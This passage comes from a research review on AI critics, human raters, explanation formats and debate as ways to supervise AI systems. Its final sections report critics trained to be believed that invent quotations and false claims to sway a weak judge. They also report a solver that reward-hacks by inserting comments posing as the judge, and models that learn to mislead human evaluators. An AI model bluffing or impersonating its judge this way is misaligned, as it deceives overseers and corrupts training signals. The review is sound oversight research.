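Curl's reports remained slow to judge despite the reproductions. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Length is part of the problem, as reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. In late October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described receiving about ten new reports a day, and the project decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded. In the formula from Trębacz and colleagues, a reproduction reduces the work of verifying that a bug exists, but not the work of deciding whether it matters. GitHub now asks reporters for only a short summary, the steps to reproduce the problem and a statement of its impact.

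These maintainers are experts, and the curl team rejected 40 of 45 security claims that came with reproductions, so they evidently did not accept a claim just because it had one. Less experienced raters might be easier to persuade. No project here sent its maintainers the same reports with and without reproductions, so their experience does not establish the acceptance rates H and F for either format.

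### Flaws that no test can show

Some true flags have no useful test. No test can settle whether the name `n_lists` is too vague, for example.

Poor design is similar but more serious. Of the 158 practitioners who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes are harder to approve, 43 mentioned needless complexity, duplication or code that will be hard to maintain. Such code can give the right result on every input, but it causes problems later, when somebody has to change it.

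Missing requirements are even harder to test for, because a test checks the work against an expectation that somebody already has. In the same group, 64 people mentioned missing knowledge of the project, including business rules and constraints that nobody had written down. Once someone states such a constraint, a critic can often write a test for it, but until then the program may pass every test and still not do what is needed.

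A test can suggest some flaws but not prove them. If a critic claims that a program never finishes on a certain input, a test with a ten-second limit shows only that the program did not finish within ten seconds. Any proof has to come from reasoning about the code.

Attention to tests may draw reviewers away from flaws in design and maintainability. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by the time they spend on them. For AI-written changes, running the code and checking tests moved up the ranking, while weighing design and maintainability moved down. This is only a hint, because a ranking forces some activities down when others move up, and the study didn't measure actual time. But it suggests that requiring a failing test with every flag, which makes sense for security rewards, would be a poor rule for code review in general. A critic bound by that rule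 would never mention a bad design, and a rater used to its flags might not think to look for one.

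## What can be checked quickly when nothing can be run?

A rater can't test a date or a step in a proof by running it, but a critic can support a flag about one with short evidence, such as a quotation or a calculation, that the rater may be able to check in under a minute. This helps only if the evidence settles the question and the rater thinks it is worth checking.

### Explanations as certificates

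*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's advice. Its example is a maze. If an AI system says only that a route to the exit exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Computer scientists call such an aid a certificate. For many problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, even though finding one may take an enormous amount of time.

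By this standard, an explanation needs to help the reader verify the answer, and it hardly matters whether it describes how the AI system really reached that answer. Suppose an AI system labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the system, but the reader can't learn from them that the review ends by calling the film terrible. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating his birthplace is conclusive. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format alone doesn't determine whether people can verify the answer.

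Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people working with the AI system did better than either could alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores, without explanations. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and the sorting takes judgement. For example, they judged that the LSAT arguments in Bansal and colleagues' study did not allow verification, although an LSAT question contains everything needed to assess an argument about it. Two of the five successes also used interactive explanations, which may help for other reasons.

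Even a very poor adviser can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI system that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the system is right, accepts those answers and solves the rest alone, the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Similarly, a critic that is usually wrong might not lower accuracy if its flags were this easy to check, although raters would spend time dismissing the false ones.

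Often a judge can verify only one side of a question. A drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, and a bad quotation doesn't prove that a flag is false. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the person must decide which exit is nearest. They predict that drawing the route to one exit won't help much, because the person still has to find the other two. Raters who compare two chatbot answers have the same problem, because confirming a flaw in one answer doesn't show that the other is better unless the critic has examined both.

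### When people bother to check

A rater who could verify a flag may still not do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking the AI system's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against agreeing with it, which takes no effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when checking takes much less effort than doing the task, and when a correct answer is worth that effort.

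Suppose a rater thinks a flag has a 40% chance of being false, and would give up five minutes to avoid accepting a false one. Checking is worth up to two minutes if it always gives the right verdict, so the rater would look at a quotation but skip a ten-minute investigation. The five minutes reflect only the harm to the rater, which may be almost nothing for someone paid by the item, even if the mistake does the developer serious harm.

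Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. The AI system suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time without it. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

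The table compares the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios are calculated from the paper's estimates, which appear to be differences in log-odds.

| Comparison | Ratio of odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No route vs highlighted route, easy maze (10 × 10) | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No route vs highlighted route, medium maze (25 × 25) | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
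| No route vs highlighted route, hard maze (50 × 50) | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written vs highlighted route, hard maze | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per maze, hard maze | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance only on hard mazes, which take the most work to solve without help. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that it made no difference on easy mazes, but the interval for those is far too wide to establish that.

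The written version gave the same route as a list of directions (left, up, right and so on). People who saw it accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. So the same information helped when people could check it at a glance, but not when they had to trace it word by word. The directions contained no argument, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether prose persuades.

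In a small additional study, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. The experimenters could add the colour only because they knew where the error was, so a critic that raises a false flag by mistake could not give this warning.

The effect of the bonus supports the other half of the account, that people check more when they have more to lose from a mistake. Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters also received a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not make them less likely to follow bad reasoning. This may be because people who look carefully at a route will notice the wall, but can read a summary carefully without noticing that it is misleading.

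### Can the account explain the conflicting studies?

Vasconcelos and colleagues reconcile earlier results by comparing the effort of doing a task with the effort of checking an explanation. In the review task of Bansal and colleagues, people could judge a review almost as easily as they could check the explanation, so the explanation saved them little effort. LSAT questions were hard, but the argument in the explanation was also hard to follow. Explanations did help people detect errors in a study of open-ended factual questions, where finding an answer takes work and a supporting passage reduces that work.

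This is plausible, but nobody measured the effort of doing the task or checking the explanation in the earlier studies, and a disappointing result can easily be blamed afterwards on a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too difficult. Before the mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two studies in which an AI system answered questions about Wikipedia text and highlighted the answer. They saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early. They now think that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was too easy, because people could skim for key words. They may be right, but the clear results come from mazes, and the attempt closest to checking a quotation showed little. A better test would time both the task and the check beforehand, and then predict which explanations will help.

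### Sources that few people open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which checking an answer took an extra click. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

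| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages. A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which can happen because the questions were misleading. Links raised d′ by about 0.5 and barely changed the criterion, as the checking hypothesis predicts. Explanations raised d′ much less and made people more willing to accept any answer.

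Yet people opened a link in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. When the chatbot was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they had opened a link, 24% if they had not opened any and 20% if there were no links. People chose whether to open links, so part of the difference may be due to differences between those who did and those who didn't. Even after opening a link, people usually accepted the wrong answer. The links led to whole web pages, and readers still had to find the relevant passage.

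In *Show me the evidence*, where the documents opened in the same window, people in every group relied on them to check the AI system's claims. They also named this evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI system was right or wrong. The two tasks differed in other ways, but the designer of an AI critic would do well to put the evidence next to the flag.

### Four short justifications

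A critic can give a rater at least four kinds of short evidence without running anything. The times in the table are guesses for short texts, because these studies did not time such checks.

| Justification | What the rater checks | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation with its place | The words appear there and conflict with the work | 20 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Pointer to the first wrong step | The step does not follow from the ones before it | 30 seconds to several minutes |
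| Two contradictory passages | Both appear in the work and cannot both be true | 15 seconds to a minute |
| Small recalculation | The numbers are the right ones and the sum is correct | 10 to 30 seconds |

**Quotations.** A program can confirm that a quotation is word for word, as Google DeepMind's fact-checker did, but the rater still has to decide whether it bears on the flag. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue that a claim was false. The claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT cited real proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had already been there. People in the experiment often said that explanations convinced them because they quoted the retrieved passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. A rater who finds the quoted words in the source may feel that the check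 is finished without considering whether they support the flag.

In a long derivation, a mistake spoils whatever depends on it, so a critic that points to the earliest one saves the rater from reading the rest. ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this task with 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts marked where the errors are, and a model has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is right. The critic should also say what is wrong with the step, because a pointer only tells the rater where to look. The pointer can mislead if the critic has misread a sound step, or if the solution merely skips an obvious line. A rater who doesn't see why a step follows may take that as proof of an error.

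**Contradictions** can be checked without an outside source and often with little expertise. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such an explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Most people therefore missed or ignored the contradiction, so a critic could help a lot by putting the two passages side by side. But a contradiction doesn't show which passage is wrong, and some are only apparent, such as two population figures from different years. Critics can also invent contradictions, as in the Neptune example, where ChatGPT wrote that having 14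 moons contradicts having more than 13.

**Recalculations.** For the claim about Brazil, the critic could write "213 ÷ 430 = 0.50, which is less than two thirds". Anyone with a calculator can confirm the division, but not that 213 and 430 are the right numbers. In a preliminary study for the same paper, people asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the answer wrong because it used the wrong board size. A critic that repeated the doubling with the same board size would have confirmed the mistake. One participant noticed it only after checking sources.

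### Two flags, rewritten

Suppose a chatbot's answer gives Einstein's birthplace as Munich. A critic could flag this in persuasive prose:

> The biographical details here are unreliable. The answer confuses Munich, where Einstein grew up, with the city where he was born. Many people assume Munich was his birthplace, but a careful reading of his early life shows otherwise.

Everything in this paragraph is reasonable, but the rater can't confirm any of it without looking elsewhere. The same flag with one checkable item is shorter:

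> Wrong birthplace. The Wikipedia article on Einstein has: "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm".

Now suppose the answer correctly says Ulm and the critic wrongly insists on Munich. To write the persuasive version, the critic needs to do little more than swap the cities, and it will sound as knowledgeable as before. The short version is much harder to fake. The passage in Fok and Weld's example also mentions that the family moved to Munich in 1880. The critic could quote that accurately, but a rater who asks whether it gives a birthplace will see that it doesn't.

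The mathematical example asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. The solution has three steps:

1. There are 50 numbers divisible by 2.
2. There are 20 numbers divisible by 5.
3. The total is 50 + 20 = 70.

In persuasive prose, the flag might read:

> The solution makes a common mistake in combining overlapping groups. It treats the two conditions as independent when they are not, which makes the total too high and undermines the conclusion.

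With a pointer and one item to check, it becomes:

> Step 3 is wrong. The number 10 is counted in step 1 and again in step 2.

The rater only has to notice that 10 is divisible by both 2 and 5. The rater doesn't need to know the general rule for overlapping groups or work out that the right total is 60.

A quick check can also lead a rater to accept a false flag on a correct solution. Suppose step 3 were 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, which subtracts the ten numbers that the earlier steps counted twice. A critic might object, "Step 3 is wrong. It removes 10, which is divisible by 2." A hurried rater could confirm that 10 is divisible by 2 and accept the flag. But the 10 in step 3 is the count of numbers included twice, and subtracting it leaves each of them counted once. The short form makes the false flag easier to refute for a rater who understands the step, but perhaps no harder to believe for one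 who doesn't.

### What expert-marked errors make testable

To study how raters respond to such justifications, researchers need work in which they know where each error is and what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides this in five datasets. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming. For the fifth, experts labelled each sentence of model-written text in fields including law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language, and criticised the flawed sentences. Some annotations in the other datasets identify the first wrong step or describe the mistake in a medical argument. The datasets include correct solutions as well as flawed ones.

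These labels let an experimenter check whether a judge found the actual error or merely rejected a bad solution, and the two rates can differ greatly. Part of the programming data consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. Human annotators described the same fault in the argument as a reference annotator in only 26% of these cases, and the best AI model did so in 40%. For arguments that reached the wrong verdict, the figures were 60% and 77%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flawed reasoning is harder to spot when its conclusion is right. If so, raters will often accept a true flag along with a false reason for it.

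Some of these disagreements may come from the labels, since experts can describe the same fault differently and a language model decided whether two descriptions matched. Even the location of the first error can be unclear. When the model o3 saw both the correct and the flawed solution to a problem, its description of the first error matched the author's for 90.5% of the mathematics problems but only 78.5% of the science ones. So a rater who rejects a pointer may have a reasonable objection.

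The data could also supply true flags, taken from experts' annotations, and false flags, made by claiming an error in a correct solution. An experimenter could then show raters the same flags with different justifications and measure H and F. Recchia and colleagues tested AI models, so their results do not show which format would help people. They also caution that experts or models introduced many of the errors deliberately, and that a deceptive AI system might make different ones.

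### Does a short justification leave out too much?

A single quotation can omit the sentence that changes its meaning. It can also make a true flag look unsupported. This probably happened to some right answers in the conservation experiment when people saw three paragraphs instead of the whole article. Some flags have no single decisive piece of evidence. To show that a report neglects an important objection, a critic may have to describe the objection and explain why it matters. One quotation would make such a flag look weaker or more certain than it is.

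Linking to the full source doesn't answer the objection in practice, because few people open links. Showing the quoted words in bold, with a few lines on either side, would preserve more context and add little to read. A critic could also keep its longer argument behind a button for raters who want it. This might avoid some of the harm that Google DeepMind's fact-checker did when it displayed its reasoning and judgement beside the quotations, but none of these studies tested this arrangement.

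None of these studies tested the effect of length alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* limited explanations to 180 words to reduce differences in length, and *Show me the evidence* matched the lengths of its two kinds of explanation. Si and colleagues compared short explanations that argued for a verdict with much longer passages of evidence, so the material differed in kind as well as length. The maze experiments kept the route the same and changed how easily people could follow it, which is different from changing the number of words.

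A longer critique might make a false flag more believable, since psychologists have found that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. It might also give an attentive rater more chances to notice a mistake. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to keep the flag and its checkable item fixed and vary only the amount of surrounding text.

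## Does showing the case for and against help?

Showing both sides usually makes people less ready to follow an AI system. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell when the system is right, except where one side can supply something to check. The rationale is that if written reasons make false flags more believable, seeing the best reply to each flag could help the rater judge it. Suppose a critic writes that `n_lists` crashes when n is 0, and a second model, asked to defend the code, writes that it returns an empty list. A rater who doesn't know Python still has to decide which to believe.

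### Eight exam problems with half the answers wrong

Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations on people who had little chance of working out the answers themselves. High school graduates judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI model, DeepSeek R1, had got four of the eight right. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and everyone saw the problem and R1's answer. Four of the groups also saw one of the following:

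- R1's reasoning trace, the long text it produced before answering.
- A summary of that trace.
- A one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct.
- A two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
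| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. (Other figures in the paper imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with the answer only and 55% with a trace, which changes little.)

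The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People with two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers, but people with reasoning traces were just as accurate and had a slightly higher d′. Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left the acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, although the abstract states that they made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct.

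The group shown only the answer was the least accurate, barely better than chance. Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with the answer only (47%) and lowest with two-sided explanations (41%), although they write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased it.

These rankings are all uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Even the 11-point fall from 58% with one-sided explanations to 47% with two-sided ones is within that range. The results section gives no significance tests.

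The case against was also weak criticism. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against listed mistakes people could make on such a problem, such as forgetting a factor of one half, with no claim that R1 had made them. A model could write such a list about almost any answer, so it may encourage doubt without giving readers a reason to doubt this one. The two-sided text also had twice the length limit of the one-sided text, and both of its halves were hedged ("might be correct"). Any of these differences could have made people stricter.

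The benefit may depend on what people already know. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 47% when they saw only the answer and 57% when they saw both sides. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80% with only the answer and 62% with both sides. These subgroups are small, but a case against a correct answer could plausibly make someone who had been right doubt it.

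### Less deference, but little more discernment

Other experiments with two-sided explanations fit this pattern. In the study by Si and colleagues, showing arguments for both verdicts raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's usual one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. It brought no significant gain over showing retrieved passages. If agreeing with ChatGPT counts as acceptance, d′ was about 0.75 with either one or two sides, while c moved from −0.76 to −0.23. The second side removed most of the leniency, but people could tell when ChatGPT was right only about as well as before. At those rates, showing both sides gives higher overall accuracy than showing one only if the AI system is right less than 60% of the time.

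Raters did not over-rely on Jain and colleagues' fact-checker when it presented arguments for opposite verdicts side by side, but they did no better than raters without help and significantly worse than raters who saw quotations. In Sekwenz and colleagues' content-reporting experiment, showing both sides compared favourably only with giving a single explained suggestion.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI model was usually right. The 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Everyone guessed first, then half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and finally everyone questioned a chatbot. The model's answer was right on three of the four questions.

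People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time at the end, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The arguments did not significantly increase the overall gain in accuracy. They helped when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer, but they were not significantly more selective about when to follow it. Their stated probabilities were less accurate than the other group's.

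### Debates before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over one or more rounds, and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater who makes a false claim will usually lose, because the opponent can show that the claim is false.

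Debate first clearly helped human judges in a study with human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly experienced competitive debaters to argue about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software verified as exact. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer that was right half of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

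A useful reply has to include the important arguments and evidence and respond to the judge's reasoning. In 46% of the judges' errors after debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate before anyone could answer their final reasoning.

By 2024, AI debaters were good enough for debate to help human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories and verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. Even a single, possibly dishonest adviser helped a great deal, probably because the judges had no other access to the story. A rater who can read the code or the answer under review starts with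 much more information, and may gain less from either format.

More recent debates have covered factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell slightly after consultancies, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, with 100 words per turn and no hidden text to quote. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Only the debate group improved significantly, but it had started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to rise. The nine-point difference in final scores could be chance,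 since the percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people. The result is encouraging evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but judgments that are 57.6% accurate on a choice between two statements are still a poor basis for training labels.

Combining judges' verdicts helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues found that groups that took a majority vote after the debate were right 62.5% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

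### Judges that check and judges that defer

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85% to 79%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and another copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it could check any objection itself.

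Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, where the score gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge usually worked through the critic's claims itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

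Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The pairings that benefited also contained the more capable models, so general ability might explain both the checking and the gains. But the distinction makes sense for people too, since a rater can learn more from the case against a flag by checking its claims than by treating it as a second opinion.

The study also comes closest to testing whether a reply to a flag adds anything. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first message. The full version added two rounds in which the solver defended its work and the critic responded. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions 94% to 99% of the time, so the added rounds rarely changed the verdict. However, when these critics were wrong, they had mostly approved bad solutions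 and had seldom invented objections, so there were few false flags for a reply to refute. The judges were already checking the true ones. A reply might matter more with a critic that often invents objections.

### When a reply informs the rater

A reply informs the rater when it contains evidence that would be hard to produce if the flag were true. The defence of `n_lists` could include the call `n_lists(0)`, which would let a rater dismiss the crash flag without judging which model sounds more knowledgeable. The defender has no such evidence against the true flag about shared lists.

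A reader who sees only two opposing arguments may also be unable to tell which is right. In an example from Si and colleagues, ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. It stated that he ranked third in one argument and fifth in the other, and cited "the evidence from Wikipedia" both times. People in that experiment most often chose the side that seemed more convincing (42% of their comments). In another 27%, both sides supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. That failure is a useful clue only while models are bad at defending falsehoods.

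The 100-flag example shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose the flags come with written arguments, and a defender can supply a working refutation for 30 of the 40 false flags and none of the 60 true ones. If raters reject every flag they see refuted and treat the rest as before, they will accept about 6 false flags instead of 24 and still accept 51 true ones, and d′ will rise from 0.78 to 2.07. Now suppose the defender answers every flag with equally plausible prose. The raters might return to the acceptance rates they had with bare flags, 70% of true flags and 40% of false ones, which would leave d′ at 0.78 even though they had read two arguments per flag.

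A reply can't refute a nitpick, but it may remind the rater to ask whether the point matters, which a confident flag alone might not do. None of these experiments measured whether replies have this effect.

A two-sided display can also make a question seem more open than it is. If 95% of a critic's flags are true, an equally long and fluent defence against each one misleads the rater about the odds. Allowing the defender to concede, as the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could, would avoid some of this. A concession would then be some evidence that the flag is true, provided the defender does not concede too easily.

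### Options without a recommendation

The evaluative approach goes further and drops the recommendation. The AI system sets out evidence for and against each option, and the person decides. Without a verdict to defer to, the person may have to think about the evidence. For code review, the critic could show the evidence for each answer to "Does changing one of the lists change the others?" without raising a flag.

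Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested something similar on tasks such as spotting deceptive AI behaviour and checking facts. A Claude Sonnet model supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters saw neither the model's ranking nor its confidence. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters and compared it with the answers of unassisted groups:

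| | No help | Candidate answers with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right where Sonnet's own answer was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Where Sonnet was right, showing people the candidate answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points. So people moved towards Sonnet's answers even though nobody had told them which answer was its top candidate. On two of the datasets, when the model's top candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, few of the people who chose a listed answer picked the right one: 11% on one dataset and 16% on the other.

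Even with the ranking hidden, raters who compare rationales may tend to choose the answer the model ranks first, because the model probably writes a better rationale for it. The list also sometimes lacked the right answer. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points when raters saw the candidate answers, which the model had written without searching the web. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

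The experiment only partly tests the evaluative approach, because raters saw reasons for each candidate but none against. The rationales also did not have to contain anything a rater could check. A fairer test would show the strongest checkable evidence for and against each option, and leave either side blank if the model could find none.

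## What happens when critics are rewarded for being believed?

Rewarding a critic when raters accept its flags makes the flags more believable, but makes them more truthful only to the extent that raters can tell true flags from false ones. The argument for this is simple arithmetic, but the evidence is less direct because most of it comes from AI judges or from models that learned to defend answers rather than criticise them.

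### What the reward pays for

Suppose a developer trains a critic on raters' verdicts. The critic writes a flag, and a rater accepts or rejects it. An accepted flag earns one point and a rejected flag earns nothing. The training algorithm then adjusts the critic to write more flags like the ones that scored well. At no step does the algorithm receive any information about whether a flag was true. On average, true flags earn H and false flags earn F, so if a share t of the flags is true, the average reward per flag is

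t × H + (1 − t) × F

In the 100-flag example, where 60 flags are true, this gives:

| | Bare | With prose | With a runnable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per flag | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Correct verdicts by raters | 66 | 67 | 90 |
| Extra reward per flag if 70 flags were true | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.080 |

A critic rewarded for being believed will learn to give written reasons if it tries all three formats. Runnable tests lead to 24 more correct verdicts than bare flags but earn the critic the same reward. With tests, judges accept more of its true flags and reject more of its false ones, and the gain in reward equals the loss.

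The last row is 0.1 × (H − F). A critic that writes bare flags can gain 0.03 points per flag by finding real flaws more often, or 0.17 by adding arguments to the flags it already has. Finding real flaws more often raises the reward by much only when H and F are far apart, as they are with tests.

The incentive is worst when the work has no flaws. A critic that stays silent earns nothing, while one that raises a false flag with a written argument earns 0.6 points on average. Deducting a point for each rejected flag doesn't solve this. If F is the probability that the judge accepts a false flag, the flag would then earn 2F − 1 points on average, which is −0.2 for a bare flag but +0.2 for one with a written argument. The deduction would therefore deter only false flags that the judge would probably reject.

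Raters might notice that critics are inventing flaws and become stricter. But a reward model trained on their earlier verdicts will repeat the raters' old mistakes until someone retrains it.

### A critic trained to convince a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic in nearly this way, with an AI model as the judge. One Gemini model learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge, a weaker Gemini model, read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was the share that it was incorrect. Neither reward depended on the true answer.

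The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Instead, it pointed out steps the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and complained about ambiguities in the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. This easily swayed the judge. These observations come from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, without counts, but they are consistent with the arithmetic, since the critic bluffed more when the judge could check less.

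In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error.

Even so, training with a critic improved the solver. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and held up much better as training continued. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge's own, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. A critic can therefore improve another model's work even when many of its flags are unreliable, but those flags are still a problem for a person who has to read them.

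Training models to persuade may help judges only when the models train against an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that AI judges answered reading questions more accurately when the models they judged had trained to win debates. They found no such improvement when the models had trained to persuade without an opponent. People may respond differently from AI judges, as they did in the debates run by Carro and colleagues.

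### Answers trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with human evaluators, although its models defended answers instead of flagging errors. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

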